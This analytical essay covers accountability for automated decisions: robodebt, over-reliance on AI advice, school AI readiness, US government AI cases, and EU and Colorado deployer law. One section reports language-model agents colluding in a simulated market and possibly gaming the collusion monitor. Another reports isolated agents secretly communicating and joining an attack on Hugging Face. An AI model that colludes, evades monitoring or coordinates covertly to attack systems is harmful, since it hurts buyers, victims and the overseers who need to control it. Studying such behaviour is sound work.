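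Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held yearly totals. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply payslips, the system spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits until June. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, and the government would demand some of her benefits back. Before robodebt, officials investigated such mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers. Under robodebt, recipients had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips several years old.

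A royal commission, which reported in 2023, found that one check after another had failed:

- Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. The proposal that went to cabinet nevertheless said that the scheme needed no new legislation.
- Officials stopped examining most cases before the demand went out.
- Members of the appeals tribunal ruled in favour of individual recipients. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients never heard of them.
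- The ombudsman investigated in 2017, but the departments misled the office.

In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. It later refunded about A$750 million and cancelled the remaining debts. It also paid A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million. The scheme was supposed to save money, but neither the government that deployed it nor the recipients gained.

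The commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and a reform to make rulings more public requires it to publish decisions that reach significant conclusions of law. A recipient who wins can now help others in the same position. This still depends on somebody bringing a case, and many people who received a robodebt letter paid without challenging it.

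### Whether a human reviewer helps

Many governments try to prevent such failures by requiring a person to review what an algorithm recommends. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) covers 41 laws, bills and official documents that prescribe or discuss such review. Washington State, for example, requires "meaningful human review" when agencies use facial recognition for high-impact decisions.

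Green thinks these policies mistakenly assume that people can tell when an algorithm is wrong. The vast majority of the research he reviews suggests that people can't do so reliably. He also thinks the policies make faulty algorithms easier to adopt, because an agency can defend a bad tool by pointing to the official who signs off each decision, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. If he is right, a reviewer may protect the deployer more than the people affected. A New York employer, for example, can avoid the city's audit law by giving a recruiter's judgement enough weight.

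Recent experiments mostly support Green's view of what reviewers can do. In a study by the European Commission's research service, about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI system built to be fair or a biased one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. A reviewer would not have helped a rejected applicant. Changing the software did help. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission unit that published the findings, says the fair system reduced gender bias, though people's own prejudices still influenced their choices.

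Medical experts can make the same mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a biased answer from a language model often kept their diagnosis or changed it for the worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The size of that effect is very uncertain.

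These results are compatible with the Swedish trial. If an AI is usually right, radiologists who rely on it will find more cancers overall, even though they are poor at catching its mistakes. The average patient benefits, but a patient whose scan the AI misreads loses much of the protection a second opinion was supposed to give her. The same seems to hold in welfare offices. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomised trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions, provided the chatbots were accurate.

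Organisations can make reviewers more careful, but instructions alone are not enough. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that people rely too much on AI partly because their incentives reward it. In its experiment, 180 people classified images with AI advice. Dynamic incentives reduced overreliance and improved the combined results of people and AI, whereas static incentives led people to game the scheme. Reviewers can also rely on AI too little. In the workshops behind *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people asked to oversee an AI grader tended to do the grading themselves. That may protect students, but it gives the school little reason to pay for the AI.

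*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, points out that it also matters which decisions a reviewer sees. Suppose a benefits office sends the quarter of cases with the lowest confidence scores to an official who catches 80% of the errors in them. If those cases contain only half of all the errors, the official catches 40% of the total, and better training could raise that to 50% at most. No one would review the claims that the software confidently rejects.

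Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises research on oversight for relying largely on controlled studies of this kind or on purely conceptual work, which reveal little about what reviewers do on the job. An official who knows that a claimant may go hungry might try harder than a volunteer sorting images, but she may also have 80 cases to clear by the end of the day.

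Green would move the main check earlier. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is suitable and give evidence that any human review will work. The public would then review the explanation, and the agency could not proceed without approval. Under such a rule, Australia's government would have had to publish its legal case for income averaging before it sent the first letter. Departments that misled an ombudsman might also have misled the public, but lawyers and welfare groups could at least have read the argument and challenged it.

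### When the institution is not ready

Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026), in *Beyond Model Readiness*, also want organisations to examine themselves before they deploy anything. All three work at an AI research centre in the Philippines' Department of Education. They describe two projects in a large public school system. Both projects had promising models but could not expand.

One project estimates young pupils' body measurements from photographs, so that staff can refer children who may need help. The team collected its first data and built an early model within two months. It then took more than six months to get approval and access to collect data at more schools. The tool has since reached about a dozen schools, but the team has held it back because its training data covered too narrow a range of pupils and there might be too few qualified people to refer children to. The other project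 listens to pupils reading aloud and looks for signs of learning difficulties. Before it could expand, internal reviewers required limits on who could see a child's risk score, rules against stigmatising labels, and a set route for referring children to help.

From these cases Legara and colleagues derive five questions for an institution:

1. Do approvals, training and timetables fit the way staff work?
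2. Can it get representative data, and keep them up to date?
3. Does it have qualified people with the authority to overrule the system and act on its results?
4. Can it pay for maintenance after the pilot ends?
5. Has it settled consent, privacy and the ways in which people can challenge a result?

The answers are supposed to determine whether a system stays in testing, goes to a small pilot or expands. Several of the questions protect pupils directly, although most look like management advice. For example, if there is nobody to act on a risk score, a child is labelled but gets no help.

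The study does not report whether any pupil was better or worse off. Delay probably spared some children a wrong or humiliating label, and it may have left others without help they needed. Legara and colleagues say that two cases from one country's schools cannot validate their framework, but they still claim that each of the five conditions is necessary. To support that claim, they would need to check whether any projects that did expand succeeded without one of the conditions, such as a maintenance budget. They leave out public trust because they think a project team can't do much about it, so a school system could pass the assessment without consulting parents.

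### Thirty American cases

A larger set of cases can show more variety, but not necessarily more about causes. Dedyaev (2026), in *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, examines 30 examples of AI in American government, ten each at federal, state and municipal level. He distinguishes AI for control, which detects violations, monitors people or restricts their access to services, from AI for support, which helps officials and residents without directly penalising anyone. He concludes that control dominates at the federal level and support in the cities, with the states in between.

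His own classification shows a weaker pattern:

| Level | Control | Support | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| State | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Municipal | 2 | 8 | 0 |

Dedyaev classes the Postal Service's mail-sorting system as control, which is surprising. Moving it to support would put support in the lead at the federal level too. Two of the state "cases" are AI laws in Colorado and Texas, not deployments. Dedyaev counts Los Angeles County as part of state government but Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, as municipal. He also gives no rule for how he chose the 30 cases, so a different selection might have produced another pattern.

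We can't tell who gains from whether an AI system is labelled "support" or "control", either. New York State's labour department uses AI to score unemployment claims for fraud, and can suspend payment before an official reviews the case. State officials credit the system with stopping more than $30 billion in fraudulent claims. If that figure is roughly right, taxpayers gain. But Robodebt also looked like a success when people counted only the money, and Dedyaev reports no figure for honest claimants who lost their payments. He lists false positives and limited chances to appeal among the dangers.

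Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at high risk of losing their homes and offers them help before that happens. The programme has served more than 700 people since 2021, and 86% of them kept their housing. Its effect depends on how many would have kept it without help. If 80% would have, the programme saved about 42 homes, and if 50% would have, it saved about 250. The county has tested the programme in a randomised trial, which can estimate the effect, and Dedyaev notes that such trials are rare. Case studies can show how a system harms or helps people, but finding out how often it does so, and how much of the change it caused, requires counting outcomes among similar people without the system.

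### Experiments on populations of AI agents

Researchers can give strict rules to one group of AI agents and lax rules to an identical group, which they can't easily do with cities. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), language models ran two competing companies in a simulated market. In every round, each company decided how much to produce of two goods, and the price of a good fell as its total output rose. The models' goal was profit. If the companies specialise in different goods, they face less competition and can charge buyers more. The models could drift into this arrangement without communicating directly.

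The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. The first had no rules against collusion. In the second, each model's instructions banned it. In the third, a program monitored the companies' output for signs of collusion and applied a published scale of penalties. These began with a warning, followed by fines that rose from 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and a persistent offender could be shut out of the market for several rounds. Companies that went back to competing could earn relief from penalties.

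| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made little difference, and one model, GPT-5 Mini, colluded more with the ban than without it. Enforcement reduced collusion in all six combinations of models. As with the fines on careless banks, the expected penalty has to outweigh the gain from breaking the rule to deter collusion.

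The deployers clearly lost, since profits fell by 16%, partly because of the fines. Buyers presumably gained, but the reported results cover only how the companies divided the market and what they earned, not what buyers paid. The monitor also looked for much the same signs of collusion that the researchers used to score the outcome. Companies might have learned to avoid those signs while keeping prices high, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that fixed thresholds encourage this. Some of the improvement may also have come from reminders, because the companies under enforcement received a notice every round with their current status and advice on how to recover, whereas the written ban never changed. But the program also applied its penalties often, issuing at least one warning or other sanction in 81 of the 90 runs and 427 fines in total.

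*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) proposes a research programme of this kind. Researchers would give matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, and vary only the rules. Törnberg's main example is science done by AI. One population might have to review other agents' papers before submitting its own, while another reviewed only voluntarily. Törnberg runs an experimental journal for AI agents that requires such reviews, so he has a stake in the idea. He wants researchers to measure what a population achieves separately from whether it keeps to the purposes people have set for it, because a rule could improve one and damage the other. He also says that no experiment can determine whether those purposes are legitimate.

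Agents also make their own informal rules. Before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. An experiment that recorded only the official rules would miss these informal ones.

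Törnberg warns against assuming that rules that work for people will work for AI agents, since an operator can copy or replace an agent, and agents may respond to incentives in unfamiliar ways. These differences also make it risky to draw conclusions about people from agents. In the simulated market, the monitor saw every company's output, never ran out of money and applied its penalties automatically. The companies could not hire lawyers, lobby for higher thresholds or move abroad. New York's regulator had none of the monitor's advantages. The fall from 50% to 5.6% therefore does not show what enforcement would achieve among employers. It is more relevant to companies that let AI agents set their prices or output, because a regulator would then have to police agents like those in the experiment.

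## Whose interests prevailed when laws on deployers were rewritten

Real companies can ask lawmakers to change the rules, unlike the AI agents in the simulated market. In 2026 the EU and Colorado rewrote their laws on organisations that use AI, shortly before the main duties were due to begin. The EU gave deployers more time, and Colorado removed several of their duties.

### What the AI Act requires of deployers

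Three articles of the EU's AI Act contain most of its duties for deployers. Article 4 applies to all deployers and concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge of staff who work with AI.

Article 26 applies to high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and credit. A deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions
- have people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the system
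- use relevant and representative input data, as far as it controls them
- monitor the system, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and report serious incidents
- keep the system's logs for at least six months
- tell people when the system makes or helps to make decisions about them

An employer must also inform workers and their representatives before it uses such a system at the workplace.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to work out who is likely to be affected, how those people could be harmed, and how they can complain, then send the results to the regulator. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to filter CVs doesn't have to make this assessment.

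Some of these duties help deployers too. A hospital that trains the people who oversee its software will probably get better results from it. But telling applicants that software is scoring them mostly helps the applicants.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament approved them in its final vote in June 2026, with 423 in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, according to its announcement. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring would have begun six days later.

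Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates in Article 113. For deployers, the main changes are these:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI literacy (Article 4) | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level among staff, as far as possible | Take measures to support its development, with no duty to guarantee any person's level |
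| Duties for hiring and similar uses (Article 26) | From 2 August 2026 | The same duties, from 2 December 2027 |
| Assessment of fundamental rights (Article 27) | From 2 August 2026, in addition to any data protection assessment | From 2 December 2027, and may reuse parts of the data protection assessment |
| Processing sensitive data, such as race, to detect bias | Special permission only for providers of high-risk systems | Deployers may do it too, where strictly necessary |
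| AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the Act | Banned from 2 December 2026 |

High-risk AI built into products such as toys and medical devices got a further year to comply, until August 2028. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct scope. The Commission can instead add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules.

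In July 2025 more than 40 large European firms, including Airbus and the bank BNP Paribas, called for a two-year pause in an open letter. They got a 16-month delay for hiring and similar uses. Digital rights groups and trade unions campaigned against the wider package of changes to EU digital law.

### Whether anyone lost protection in the EU

Parliament said it was postponing the duties to prevent legal uncertainty. The technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late, so an employer might have paid for tests in August 2026 and found a year later that they didn't match the standards. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by Slovenia's regulator AKOS, stresses that the AI Act's basic approach survived and that most of the changes concern deadlines and supervision. The Commission may limit the Act's requirements for some products only if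 other EU law protects people at least as well. On this account, the Omnibus made compliance cheaper without reducing protection.

Even the weakening of the literacy duty changes less than it seems to, because the old version only required companies to do their best. Job applicants could gain from the new permission to process sensitive data, because gaps in such data made most of New York's published audits hard to interpret. But the Omnibus doesn't require any deployer to look for bias, and an employer that fears a lawsuit may prefer not to know whether its system is biased.

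The argument that people lost protection rests on the delay. From August 2026, a job applicant in Germany would have had a right to know that an employer was using high-risk software to help assess her, and the employer would have needed a competent person to oversee it. She now has to wait until December 2027. Until then, discrimination and data protection law still apply, but she goes without the duties that would have applied before anything went wrong. Those duties matter most to people who would never find out that they had a claim.

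For some applicants, the delay could last much longer. The AI Act mostly exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its rules begin to apply, until their makers significantly change the design. The later start date gives vendors 16 more months to bring products to market under this exemption.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Omnibus for doing too little. She thinks the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly delay its requirements. Her description fits Article 26, whose duties did not change, and suggests that deployers won less than the campaign against the package implied. But a 16-month delay matters to somebody looking for a job in 2027, and it gives opponents another chance to remove a duty before it applies.

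### How Colorado lost its duty of care

Opponents of Colorado's AI law used such a chance. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* reports that he urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect. In 2025 lawmakers failed to agree on amendments and moved the start date from February to June 2026.

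xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, challenged the law in court. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. On 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. The original law never took effect.

The 2024 law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination by AI. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, contains no such duty. For an employer that screens applicants with AI, the two compare as follows:

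| Duty | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No |
| Run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact every year | Yes, except for some small employers | No |
| Tell the state's attorney general about discrimination it discovers | Within 90 days | No |
| Tell applicants beforehand that it uses AI | Yes, directly if possible | Yes, but a prominent public notice is enough |
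| Explain a rejection | Main reasons, including how the AI contributed | The decision and the AI's role in it, within 30 days |
| Let applicants correct wrong personal data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or predictions |
| Offer human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |

Most of the duties that disappeared would have made employers look for bias before it harmed anyone. Those that remain mostly help an applicant after a rejection. The employer has to send her an explanation without being asked, but she has to request a correction or a human review, and she might not do that if she doesn't suspect bias.

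The 2026 law is stronger in a few places. It requires human reviewers to be trained, to have the authority to overrule the decision, and to consider the original evidence rather than simply accept the AI's output. It covers AI that plays more than a trivial part in a decision and affects the outcome, so an employer couldn't avoid it by giving the software's score the same weight as an interview, as it could with New York's law. Holland & Knight (2026) also point out that it voids contract terms that would make one company pay for another's discrimination, so a powerful vendor can no longer sell a biased filter and leave the employer with all the liability.

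Hospitals did better than employers, because for most medical decisions they only have to give patients a general notice that they use advanced technology. Under this law, Coloradans will have a right to ask for human review when a hospital uses software to assess them for a job, but usually not when it uses similar software to assess them for treatment.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation before he sues, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. Lawmakers gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. If industry support for enforcement is a good sign that companies share the public's interest in a rule, this budget is discouraging. Applicants can still sue under the state's older discrimination law.

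### Who supported Colorado's new law

Several groups that speak for affected people supported the replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026) records a Senate committee hearing on 5 May:

| Position | Groups that speak for affected people or workers | Groups that speak for companies or other deployers |
|---|---|---|
| In support | ACLU of Colorado (civil liberties), Colorado Cross-Disability Coalition, Colorado Consumer Health Initiative, Colorado Education Association (teachers) | Colorado Technology Association, Colorado Hospital Association, Colorado Association of School Executives |
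| Wanted amendments | Consumer Reports, Towards Justice, a communications workers' union, Boulder Area Labor Council | Colorado Chamber of Commerce, Consumer Data Industry Association, American Innovators Network |

No speaker opposed the bill outright, and the committee approved it unanimously. We would not expect this table if deployers were on one side and the public on the other. But people who wanted amendments may have wanted opposite ones, and the record doesn't show support for each duty separately, so we can't tell whether the ACLU welcomed the removal of the duty of care or only tolerated it.

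Colorado's new law came out of years of negotiation between consumer advocates and companies worried about costs. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the 2024 law would make companies avoid Colorado. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the change to worries about overregulation, which were also reflected in the EU's delay and the Trump administration's efforts against state AI laws. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

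The 2024 law never applied to anybody, so none of this shows how it worked. Companies predicted it would drive business away, and supporters predicted it would prevent discrimination. Lawmakers rewrote it without testing either prediction. Deployers save the cost of the assessments, while applicants face any discrimination the assessments would have caught.

### Federal efforts to override state laws

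The pressure on Colorado came partly from the federal government. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. The order could make state lawmakers doubt whether their laws were worth defending, even though an executive order can't repeal a state law.

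The 2025 ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected, would have affected ordinary deployers because it covered automated decisions as well as AI models. Employers, for example, would have escaped much of the regulation of hiring software. Technology companies that supported overriding state laws complained about having to follow 50 different sets of rules. A single federal standard would solve that problem, but the ban didn't include one. It would have removed existing protections along with the differences between them, so much of the burden would have fallen on people affected by automated decisions.

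Other federal action has mostly concerned the companies that build the most advanced models. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes how in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Deployers who relied on those models had no formal part in the decision.

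The companies disagree about what should come next. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national AI regulator was a mistake. Ramzanali and Lenhart point out that FINRA works under a public regulator and enforces laws that Congress passed. An AI body without such a regulator or such laws would give the public much less control.

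### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

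The accord places no new duties on ordinary deployers, such as an employer or hospital that uses a model from one of the six companies, and it gives a rejected applicant no right to complain. Deployers and applicants might benefit indirectly if the audits make the models safer. The accord matters more for the six companies' use of their own models, where outsiders have the least information. The companies will pay for the audits, but they helped to shape the commitments and remain free to abandon them. Nobody can judge the results yet, because the first deadline is weeks away.

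State laws on advanced AI are just as narrow, even where they are binding. Illinois will soon require the largest developers to hire independent auditors, and California and New York require them to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Ramzanali and Lenhart think such laws may be necessary but will not cover many of the problems AI causes in other markets. In 2026, Colorado was removing duties from thousands of deployers while other American lawmakers were adding duties for a handful of developers.

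### Why a gain for deployers need not harm the public

Deployers wanted a delay in the EU and got most of what they wanted. Whether this harmed the public depends on what the postponed duties would have achieved. Suppose an employer's hiring filter wrongly rejects 40 applicants a year, who lose €1,000 each, and 16 months of compliance would cost the employer €15,000. The filter would wrongly reject about 53 people during the delay. If the duties would have prevented half of those rejections, the delay would cost applicants about €27,000, much more than the employer saved. If they would have prevented only a tenth, because the standards weren't ready, the delay would cost applicants about €5,000 and raise total welfare. Someone who wants to protect affected people could still object, because about five more applicants would be wrongly rejected without compensation.

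Colorado's weaker law may be best compared with a 2024 law that might never have applied. Suppose the 2024 law would have prevented 1,000 wrongful rejections a year but had only a 30% chance of surviving the courts and the federal government. On average, it would have prevented 300 a year. A weaker law that would prevent 400 a year, with a 90% chance of surviving, would prevent 360 on average. An organisation that cared only about applicants could then sensibly support the weaker law, which may be why some did.

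But companies can influence those odds. xAI's lawsuit made the 2024 law less likely to survive, and the threat of companies leaving the state made it less attractive to keep. If the lawsuit had cut the chance of survival from 60% to 30%, the expected benefit of the old law would have fallen from 600 to 300, and a compromise worth between those amounts would have become the better option. The support of consumer groups therefore shows that the new law was better than what they expected otherwise, but not that applicants are better off than if nobody had attacked the old one.

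From January 2028 Colorado's attorney general must report each year how many cases the office has brought and how often it has given companies time to fix violations. These figures will measure how actively the office enforces the law, but not how many people biased software has rejected. The 2024 law would have required most employers to record each year what they knew about discrimination by their systems, and would have let the attorney general demand those records. Lawmakers dropped that requirement, and so lost much of the evidence that could have shown whether the change did any harm.
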